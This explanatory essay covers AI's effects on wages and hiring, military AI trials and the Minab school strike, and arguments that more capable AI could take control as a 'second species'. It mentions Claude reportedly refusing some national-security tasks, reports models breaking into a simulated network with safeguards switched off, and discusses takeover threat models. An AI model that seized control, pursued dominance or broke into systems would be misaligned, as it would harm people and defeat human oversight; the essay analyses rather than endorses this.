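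Whether this protects wages depends on computing staying scarce. It is scarce now, and Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Use is also growing fast. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models, handled 21 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in September 2025. It handled 483 trillion in the first 27 days of September 2026, according to *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026). Some of that 23-fold growth may have come from customers who switched from other services.

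Supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year. High rents encourage companies to build more data centres, which should eventually bring rents down towards the cost of building and powering them. Scarcity would last only if something investors can't easily expand, such as electricity supply or permission to build, limited the growth of computing capacity.

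Better software can reduce wages even if computing power stays expensive to rent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year on tests of mathematics, science and games. If the cost of product descriptions fell as fast, the pay of the person in the example would drop from $40 an hour to about $3 after one year and 24 cents after two. Costs for real tasks may not follow the same trend, but a worker who competes directly with a machine can earn no more than it costs to get the same output from the machine.

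Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that past wage growth is a poor guide to the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Wages rose over the past two centuries even as machines took over much of the work. Those machines automated some tasks and left others to people, whose remaining work often became more valuable. AGI, which Barnett defines as technology that can stand in for human workers in all tasks, would leave nothing that only people could do. Adding billions of machine workers to the same amount of land and equipment would make each extra worker, human or machine, less valuable. Wages could then fall too low for people to feed themselves, while machines could keep working at that rate.

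The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a related result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). His model separates work that is essential for growth from work that is not. As computing expands, machines take over all the essential work, while people may keep some of the rest. Wages approach the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, as in the example above, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. People would not necessarily become poorer, since a small share of a vastly larger economy could still be a decent wage, but the economy would carry on much the same without their work.

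Several replies to the optimists say that comparative advantage determines how tasks are divided but does not set pay. *AGI will not make labor worthless* notes that many people already can't earn enough to live well, including about a billion in Africa who can't afford a healthy diet. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people could keep an advantage in a few leftover tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages. Horses are a common comparison because they were still useful after the car arrived but had much less work. Unlike horses, people can own shares and vote for pensions, but their income would then come from property and politics rather than from their usefulness.

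People also buy some of the same things that machines need. If data centres outbid farms for land and electricity, food becomes more expensive and a wage of $40 an hour buys less. Smith admits that his argument fails if people and machines compete for the same scarce resources. The optimists have shown that human work could still be useful even if machines surpassed people at everything, but not that it would pay a living wage. If present trends in the cost of AI continue, people will probably eventually need a deliberate limit on computing or some other source of income to support themselves.

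### What has happened to hiring

Machines are far from doing everything, but some effects on hiring are already visible. Borri and colleagues compared 34.8 million US job advertisements with the growing use of AI agents. They estimated each company's exposure from how closely its share price moved with weekly growth in agent use on OpenRouter, after adjusting for overall market movements. Companies with high exposure later mentioned AI agents more often in official filings and calls with investors, which suggests the measure has some validity.

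A company one standard deviation above the average in exposure, meaning more exposed than roughly five companies in six, had 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine months. The researchers also studied Anthropic's September 2025 release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent. Before the release, there was no clear difference in advertising between more and less exposed companies. Over the following six months, growth was 4.7% lower for each standard deviation of exposure.

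Nearly all of the decline was in junior jobs. The researchers found no clear effect on senior jobs and no fall in advertised wages. They compared companies with each other, so they can't tell whether total employment fell. Workers whom one company didn't hire may have found jobs at another. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations about many things besides AI. The companies showed no difference before the release, which makes an unrelated cause less likely, but another change that hit the same companies that autumn could still explain part of the result.

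Evidence from programming fits the same pattern. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that companies hired fewer technical staff within a year of adopting AI coding assistants, and that hiring fell most in junior roles with the most coding. In experiments, beginners gain the most from such tools, but an employer that gets more from each beginner doesn't necessarily want more of them. If experienced programmers can hand simple work to an agent, the company may not need anyone new to do it.

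Interviews suggest that companies adjust to AI mostly by hiring fewer people. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use its model Claude. About two thirds had hired fewer people because of AI, ten had hired more, and only two had laid off workers because AI automated their jobs, according to Head Topics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*. Anthropic interviewed only its own customers, so the companies don't represent businesses in general.

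Hiring fewer beginners could also create a shortage of experts later. At one law firm in the study, young lawyers lost a chance to learn when AI began writing first drafts of some documents. The firm now has junior and senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts together. That may work for a firm that still employs young lawyers, but it doesn't help those who can't get hired.

Freelancers have less protection, because a client who no longer needs them stops posting jobs. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, which followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% for the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Education, work history and client ratings became less useful for predicting who would get hired, while hourly rates became more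 useful. Clients apparently began to treat freelancers as more interchangeable and to give more weight to price.

Small freelance jobs have declined most. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Beginner-level projects on the site fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, while the whole market fell by 19.1%. AI may not be responsible for all of the decline in beginners' work, since the whole market also shrank.

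The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, well inside the range where Upwork says clients are leaving, yet machines fail most of the index's projects. The two findings differ partly because the index has relatively little of the writing that language models do well, and partly because clients don't always need professional quality. Machines can therefore displace people before they surpass them. For example, a shop owner may accept a mediocre poster that takes five minutes and costs almost nothing, even though an evaluator would reject it next to a designer's version.

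AI has also created some work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. But Huxiu reports that the number of generative AI and creative production contracts on Upwork grew by 90% in a year, while average pay per contract fell by 13%. Clients wanted expert experience for nearly half of the AI-related projects in computing, so those projects offer little to the beginners who have lost work.

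### How quickly organisations change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the technology's abilities. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended work. They want institutions to reform and societies to become more resilient, instead of preparing only for superintelligence or defending the status quo.

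About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit from AI, and that share had not grown. Many companies have bought AI tools without reorganising their work around them.

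The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 775 leaders about AI. Only 11% said their organisations had included AI's expected effects in workforce and financial plans throughout the business, according to Business News This Week's *Just 11% of Companies Have Fully Integrated AI Implications into Workforce Planning* (2026). Over the next two years, 39% expected AI to reduce full-time staff slightly, 8% expected a significant reduction, and 5% expected an increase.

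Badly used AI can also create extra work. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of 1,150 US workers, 40% of whom had received poor AI-generated work in the past month that they or a colleague had to redo. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Jones that he expected people and AI together to outperform either alone for a time, but that "as with chess it will eventually be more efficient to use AIs alone". At that point, a company would have less reason to keep people involved, and removing human reviewers would speed up its work.

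The freelance market shows the risk of relying too much on institutions to slow the adoption of AI. Clients there don't have to retrain a department or negotiate with a union, and they have already changed what they buy. New companies can also organise themselves around AI agents from the start and hire few people. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are probably right that laws and established procedures slow change in hospitals, banks and government departments. Their argument is weaker where customers can easily switch to a cheaper supplier, since an established firm may then have to change as fast as its newest competitor.

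## Military tasks: where machines outperform people and where they do not

Armed forces test machines mostly in simulations and contests, because a commander may find out that a plan was bad only after carrying it out. Military work calls for several different skills, and machines are better at some than others. They have beaten skilled people at flying and planning under controlled conditions, and they can break into well-protected simulated networks. They also greatly speed up the search for targets, though not always safely. Their judgement in command has hardly been tested properly.

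### Flying and aiming

In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. Heron Systems, a small company, won with a program it had trained by reinforcement learning. The program then fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator and won all five fights.

The rules favoured the program. It was always given the other aircraft's exact position, which a real pilot has to look for, and both sides could use only guns. The program also relied on head-on attacks, firing as the two aircraft flew towards each other. US Air Force training rules forbid these attacks because of the risk of collision, but the program could not be killed and only lost points if it crashed. Such tactics could make sense for a cheap uncrewed aircraft, but an air force with few aircraft would have to penalise losses more heavily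 when training the program.

DARPA and the Air Force later installed similar programs in the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over. The flights showed that a program can fly a real fighter in a close-range dogfight, but DARPA did not announce who won, so they did not show that it can beat a human pilot.

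Autonomous drones have beaten champion human pilots in races. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported in Nature that their system, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, steering by its own camera and motion sensors. Eight of its ten losses followed a collision with a gate or the other drone, and the other two came from being slower. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat former champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. In both cases the course was fixed and the developers could prepare for it, while a military drone often has to fly somewhere new under fire.

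Some drones used in combat in Ukraine already steer themselves for the last stretch of an attack. An operator typically picks the target over a video link, and software then keeps the drone on course even if jamming cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The software's main advantage is that it needs no radio signal, since a human pilot with a clear picture might aim just as well.

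Pilots also have to be willing to use AI assistance. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could do anything, convinced that it would endanger him.

### Planning

The US Air Force has made some of the most direct comparisons between machines and military planners in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams build planning tools, and military crews work on the same problems. The task is to produce a course of action, a plan for which aircraft, weapons and supporting units will do what, and when.

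The task in DASH-2, a contest held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, was to match a target with a weapon and the aircraft or other platform that carries it. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews at work and then designed their tools around what they saw. According to The War Zone, crews with AI then competed against crews without it, so the contest as a whole did not pit machines against people.

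Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced 10 in about eight seconds, 400 times the rate. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. For example, the software chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

A mistake like that is easy to miss, and catching it requires knowing the weapon well. Some of the time saved in writing plans therefore goes into checking them. The general who described the results blamed the two-week schedule, which left the developers little time to build in checks. That explanation is plausible, since the Air Force had reported no extra mistakes in DASH-1, where AI made planning only seven times as fast.

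The result that most favours machines comes from DASH-3, an Air Force experiment in September 2025. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that crews from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool took less than a minute and scored 97%.

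Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* lists problems ranging from routine to strange, including planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, investigating an unexplained electromagnetic signal, and protecting a Navy vessel drifting without power. Most of the human participants had trained only for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The humans had an hour for the problems, under deliberate pressure, and worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

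Machines and people received the same briefing of roughly 20 pages, which included the commander's aims and spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. Once the clock was running, people forgot or misremembered parts of it, and the best tools did not. But the machine's 97% also took a good deal of human work beforehand, because the company behind the winning tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could use them.

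The comparison is also between the best of several tools and the typical human result, so presumably the best crew did better than 48% and the other tools did worse than 97%. Henley does not give the number of plans behind either percentage. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the AI plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crews something to build on.

Even so, the scenario was a fair test of war, which often confronts tired people with problems they never trained for. A planner that remembers every missile's range under pressure has an advantage. The experiment is weaker evidence about how machines compare with an experienced joint staff that has its usual data and a day to think. It also covered only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force counts between a problem and an executable plan, and the colonel in charge told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was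 ready for operational use.

When software produces plans quickly, choosing among them becomes the harder task. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that two companies' systems in the 2025 series produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to read the solutions to a single problem, so in practice the officer would look at the few that the software ranked highest. The ranking then matters almost as much as the plans, and an officer who approves the top option makes less of the decision than it appears.

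The Air Force again observed faster decisions in a 2026 follow-up experiment called MASH, according to *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026).

### Cyber operations

Machines have improved fastest at breaking into computer networks. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own.

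The institute switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for the test. No team watched the network or responded, and a technical error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

The lack of defenders in the test matters most for military use. An attacker can fail many times in an unwatched network and still get in, but one clumsy attempt against an alert opponent can reveal the attack and close the route. The result is strong evidence that machines can find ways into well-built networks, but weaker evidence that they can stay hidden inside one during a war.

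### Finding targets

Armed forces already use AI to find targets on a very large scale. The main American system is Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs for the Pentagon. It puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence into a single display. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, the system can identify and track objects and people, match weapons to targets, estimate harm to civilians and assess the damage after a strike.

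The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), citing a Washington Post report, states that Maven, which has Anthropic's model Claude built into it, helped find and rank targets. The Decoder adds that the system suggested hundreds of targets with exact coordinates. It also recommended weapons based on stocks and each weapon's past performance against similar targets, and assessed the legal grounds for strikes.

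Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports a claim by Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that would cut human work per strike from four hours to about 14 seconds. Sankar sells the system and may be exaggerating. But if the claim is even roughly right, one planner cannot be examining each target in any detail, so detailed checks must either happen elsewhere or not be happening.

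One of the first day's strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, with two Tomahawk missiles. It killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon investigation. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it that way. Satellite images showed new walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst had noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

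Officials told Bloomberg that some military staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. Sankar disputed that staff had relied too heavily on Maven and thought human error was likely. RUSI also blames people for failing to keep the intelligence up to date.

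These accounts can be reconciled. Maven passed on an old mistake, and people assumed that it was checking for such mistakes when nobody had set it up to do so. Nothing in the accounts suggests that it selected the school by itself. A slower process might have failed too, since the analyst's note was in the wrong place. But a person with an hour to study recent images would have had a fair chance of noticing the playground.

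People also set the pace of targeting. The Hindustan Times reports that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to choose targets, and that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. The Minab strike is therefore poor evidence that machines are aggressive, and better evidence that a machine can make people more destructive than they intend to be. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike.

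### What remains weakly tested

At Minab, an ordinary change in a building's use was enough to defeat the targeting process, although nobody had disguised the school. By contrast, a capable enemy works hard at deception, with inflatable tanks, false radio traffic and real headquarters under hospital roofs. Contests between machines and people mostly leave out such tricks. The AlphaDogfight program always knew where its opponent was, and the DASH-3 tools received a briefing that was meant to be accurate. An enemy who knew how a planning tool ranked its options could also try to steer it towards a bad one. People fall for tricks too, but a trick that fools one copy of a program is likely to fool every copy.

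Logistics receives less attention than targeting, though armies can run out of fuel and shells. The US Defense Logistics Agency counts more than 200 uses of AI and 55 models at various stages of deployment, according to RUSI. The Pentagon has also begun to use Maven for supply, readiness and budgeting, and its AI chief said that the war with Iran had shown the need for a better view of munitions stocks, as Executive Gov's *Cameron Stanley* reports. These examples show that the armed forces find AI useful for logistics, but not whether a machine would do better than a good quartermaster when the enemy has bombed the depot and half of the records are wrong.

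Physical work is harder still to judge from simulations. DASH-3 could not fully simulate weather, so organisers announced its effects by hand, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. Collisions caused most of Swift's defeats, even on a clean course with almost no wind. Ground forces have to cross mud, search cellars, repair broken equipment and deal with frightened civilians, often for months.

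Command involves choosing what to fight for as well as how to fight. In DASH-3, the briefing supplied the commander's aims, so the tools did not have to decide whether a target was worth the lives that would be lost or whether an order was lawful. Researchers have put language models in the role of national leaders in simulated crises, but those games show more about the models' inclinations than about their skill as commanders.

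The need for accountability also limits what armies should delegate to machines, even if machines come to make better decisions than people. RUSI argues that commanders and analysts must remain accountable even where a strike goes ahead without an explicit human decision. No court can usefully punish a program. An army could in principle hold an officer responsible for whatever a machine does, but that is fair only if the officer has the time and knowledge to overrule it, and an officer with 14 seconds per strike has neither. Better software would reduce mistakes without solving this problem.

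### What armed forces delegate today

In the United States, people formally keep the final decision on attacks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, has said that humans decide what to attack and when, while AI helps them sift vast amounts of information, according to The New Indian Express. Drew Cukor, the original architect of Project Maven, told Albergotti (2026) in *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare* that the question "Where does the human belong in this process?" would come up again in a review after Minab.

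The War Zone reported in 2025 that fewer than 50,000 of the Pentagon's three million personnel, or less than 2%, used any AI in their jobs. By the following March, most parts of the military were using Claude and Maven daily, according to The News. The two reports are compatible if a few people in each command use the tools heavily.

On 26 February 2026, two days before the attack on Iran, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with nobody involved (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). He accepted partially autonomous weapons such as those in Ukraine, and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to defence. His main objection was that frontier models were "simply not reliable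 enough" for them, and he added that such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops.

The objection is about ability, so better models could eventually remove it. But they would have to judge strangers correctly nearly every time, even though those strangers may be disguising who they are.

The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" and argued that private companies should not dictate how it conducts operations. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products. A federal judge in California ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington then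 upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Anthropic was contesting that ruling in November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The second court's majority also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work. It cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those cases. A commander who wants obedience has a reason to distrust a machine designed to refuse some orders, though civilians facing attack might feel safer if the military used one.

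Claude was still helping with operations against Iran after the six months had run out, and an official told the BBC only in October that the Pentagon had stopped using it, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said the delay showed that such tools are "not just plug and play". Sankar maintains that Maven now runs on models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, and that the change did not hamper operations. One supplier's refusal can therefore delay an army in handing tasks to machines, but cannot prevent it while other suppliers are willing to take the work.

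## The argument from human dominance over other species

Handing tasks to machines does not by itself put machines in charge, but many writers expect more capable machines to gain control eventually, because humans seem to have gained control over other species through greater ability. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people decide to do with their forests. If machines became more capable than people, human survival might similarly depend on what machines decide.

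### The second species argument

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* gives the reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. When people and other animals want the same land, people usually get it.
2. They get it because they have greater cognitive abilities.
3. So if another "species" with greater cognitive abilities appears, people will lose control of the future.
4. AI will be that species.

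The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. *Human compatible artificial intelligence*, a review of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, quotes his remark that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to people, around ten million years ago. The comparison is weakest on this point, because people build AI systems on purpose. They can design and test a system, decide whether to release it, and use one system to guard against another. The gorillas' ancestors had none of these advantages, although people may use them badly.

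The shortest version of the argument, given by Carlsmith (2024) in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, has a single premise, that AI systems with general intelligence would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than people. He concludes that this is scary. He calls the argument "very far from airtight logic" and uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. His conclusion is much weaker than the claim that people will lose control. It could be right even if the AI systems turned out to be friendly, because it is reasonable to fear something powerful whose intentions are unknown.

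Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, sets out the argument in more detail in *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020). He argues that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, that these systems will pursue large, long-term goals, that these goals will by default conflict with what people want, and that the systems will therefore gain control of humanity's future. Judging each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, he is most confident about the greater intelligence, then the loss of control, then the conflict, and least confident that the systems will have such goals. He adds that whether the systems gain control depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see inside the systems, how tightly people restrict them, and how well people cooperate with each other.

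The argument from AI Impacts moves directly from machines' abilities to their gaining control, without addressing their goals. Ngo addresses those goals, but his argument then depends on the claims he is least confident in.

### Moths, calculators and culture

Among animals in general, intelligence is a poor guide to which species prevails. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any obvious sense. A defender of the argument could reply that elephants and moths rarely want the same thing, or that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold that humans alone have crossed. The second reply may be true, but it leaves human history as the only case, and one case can't show whether a second species above the threshold would displace the first or live beside it.

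Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as those of modern humans, are the closest thing to another case. They disappeared roughly 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread into Europe. But some of their genes survive in people alive today, and researchers still disagree about why they died out.

AI Impacts also objects that "cognitive abilities" is a very broad term. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but that gives it no control over people, so proponents of the argument have to specify which abilities bring control. In the introduction to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo identifies these as the abilities people use to keep control now, such as coordinating complex societies and using advanced technology.

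That is a much better answer, partly because people can test machines on such abilities. So far, machines can write battle plans in seconds and break into well-built networks, but they still fail most freelance projects, and nobody has shown that they could keep a power station running without human hands. A group that can't keep its own electricity on depends on someone who can, however clever it is at everything else. Control may therefore depend more on a group's weakest necessary ability than on its average ability.

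People may also owe their power less to individual brains than to what they learn from one another. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes this case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in inland Australia in 1861. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate, but did not know how to prepare it safely, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were presumably no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked knowledge that had taken many generations to build up, and they could not work it out for themselves in a few weeks.

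The timing of human dominance supports Henrich. People with brains much like today's have existed for at least 100,000 years, and for most of that time they were fairly rare. Farming, cities and industry came in about the last 12,000 years, without a comparable change in the brain. Campanella (2024), in Project Syndicate, gives the common summary that bigger brains led to world domination, but this summary leaves out the long accumulation of knowledge in between.

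If Henrich is right, a single brilliant machine would resemble Burke in the desert more than a human among chimpanzees. But AI systems start with a culture because they learn from human writing, and their copies can pool what each one learns. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to take over culture altogether. He wrote that people already store much of their culture in libraries and computers. He thought that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture could pass between generations of machines without human help.

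AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a later version of the argument, which attributes human dominance to coordination as well as cognition. This answers the objection as far as ability is concerned, but it does not show that machines would cooperate with each other against people, which Karnofsky had to assume. Machines also need human cooperation as long as they depend on banks, courts and electricity companies that people run.

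Dominance does not have to end in extinction. The same list from AI Impacts includes the objection that powerful countries today do not wipe out weaker ones, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. However, colonial rule killed a great many people and destroyed some societies entirely. The colonies that won independence often did so partly because their rulers needed local labour and had to answer to voters at home. People could hope for something similar only if machines needed them or cared what happened to them.

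### The drive to survive and thrive

Humans have always had ambition as well as intelligence, so their history can't show what intelligence does without ambition. Ngo acknowledges this problem, writing that human success also required "our relentless drive to survive and thrive" and that people wouldn't have succeeded without it.

The comparison with other species therefore holds only if advanced AI systems also have such a drive, or something that works like one. Ability alone does not provide it. According to a planned summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Ngo defines intelligence by what a system could do and leaves open whether anything motivates the system to do it. By that definition, a superintelligence might do nothing until someone asked it a question.

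People got their drive from natural selection, since those who did not care about staying alive or raising children left fewer descendants. Machines might develop a drive by competing with each other, but Ngo focuses mainly on training. Many training tasks reward a system for pursuing goals, and he expects some of those goals to become broader than the developers intended. He also concedes that his arguments about goals may rely too much on thinking of machines as people.

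Other writers assume the drive to dominate without arguing for it. AI Impacts quotes a blog post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote that two species will have conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He is right about that case, but he assumes that the machine wants to be dominant.

Engineers might be able to leave that wish out. Moravec argued in *The Age of Robots* (1993) that enslaving people takes force and constant vigilance because their inherited needs work against it, whereas engineers could build a robot that enjoys its role. He pointed out that evolution has produced worker castes among social insects and mothers who sacrifice themselves for their young. These examples show that a capable creature need not be selfish, but worker ants and mothers serve their own relatives and can be ferocious towards everyone else. A machine devoted to its owner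 might be just as dangerous to the owner's rivals.

Machines can also act on orders instead of a drive of their own. Moravec imagined robots that accept instructions as general as "earn a living" or "make more robots". A robot that followed the second instruction without limit would use up as much metal and land as an ambitious one, although the ambition would belong to whoever gave the order.

Even among living things, superior power is a poor predictor of how the stronger party will behave. Carlsmith describes a documentary about Craig Foster, a diver who patiently befriended an octopus he could easily have killed. He compares it with another about Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent thirteen summers among them in Alaska before one killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith wants people to meet new kinds of mind with some of Foster's gentleness, but without assuming,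 as Treadwell did, that the affection is mutual.

### Moravec and the mammals of South America

Competition with machines could harm people even if the machines had no feelings about them. In his book *Robot*, Moravec wrote that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the passage to a much wider audience by quoting it in *Wired* (*Why the future doesn't need us*, 2000).

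Moravec wrote that marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers, populated South America before the Isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas. Placental mammals then arrived from the north with slightly more effective metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems, and they eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market.

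The exchange between the continents was lopsided. *In the Wake of Invasion* (2014), a study of South American rodents, reports that more than half of the mammal genera (groups of closely related species) now in South America descend from northern immigrants, while only about 10% of those in North America have southern ancestors. But later research casts doubt on Moravec's explanation.

Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, used nearly 20,000 fossil finds to test four possible causes: northern mammals may have crossed more often, they may have formed new genera faster once they arrived, southern natives may have died out more, or the north may have had more kinds of mammal that could cross. Their statistical methods allowed for gaps in the fossil record. The table gives some of their estimates for the Pliocene (5.3 to 2.6 million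 years ago) and for the periods on either side of it.

| | Natives of South America | Natives of North America |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the number of genera from the late Miocene to the Pliocene | 52% | 25% |
| Extinctions per genus per million years in the Pliocene | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Moves to the other continent per genus per million years in the Pleistocene | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Mammals moved in both directions at about the same rate, and the immigrants on each continent formed new genera at similar rates. The imbalance arose because mammals native to the south died out faster, which left fewer of them to go north.

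Most of these extinctions are hard to attribute to northern competitors, because many happened too early. The natives suffered their heaviest losses in the Pliocene, but the number of immigrant genera in South America rose fourfold only afterwards, in the Pleistocene. A few early arrivals could still have caused some of the losses. The climate of southern South America was also becoming cooler and drier at the time, and 37% of genera in the Argentine Pampas disappeared about 3.3 million years ago, around the time of a meteorite impact.

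South America's native mammalian predators, the sparassodonts, are the classic supposed victims of competition. These relatives of marsupials weighed from 250 grams to more than 200 kilograms. One of the last, the sabre-toothed Thylacosmilus, weighed nearly 120 kilograms. Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*, found that the sparassodonts' decline began about 17 million years ago, millions of years before placental carnivores arrived. Their extinction rate was not significantly linked to the diversity of rival predators, but it rose as some groups of their prey became less diverse. Tarquini and colleagues conclude that researchers should test for competition in such cases rather than assume it.

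*No evidence for niche competition* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compared the climates in which Thylacosmilus and two sabre-toothed cats of northern origin lived. One cat mostly lived in different climates from Thylacosmilus. The other could live in similar ones, but nobody has found its fossils in Argentina, where Thylacosmilus lived. The main comparison used only 28 fossil records, so it is weak evidence that the animals never met, but several other studies also looked for competition and did not find it.

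Carrillo and colleagues think that South America's native hoofed animals were more likely to have suffered from northern predators than from northern competitors, because they had not evolved alongside placental carnivores. In *The puzzling history of South American mammals*, a summary of the research for TheScienceBreaker, Carrillo writes that these carnivores had larger brains and more specialised teeth than the sparassodonts, so intelligence may have played some part. In an interview, *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (Azar, 2020), he also mentions parasites and diseases, and suspects a combination of causes. He says it is an oversimplification to think that southern mammals were just less competitive.

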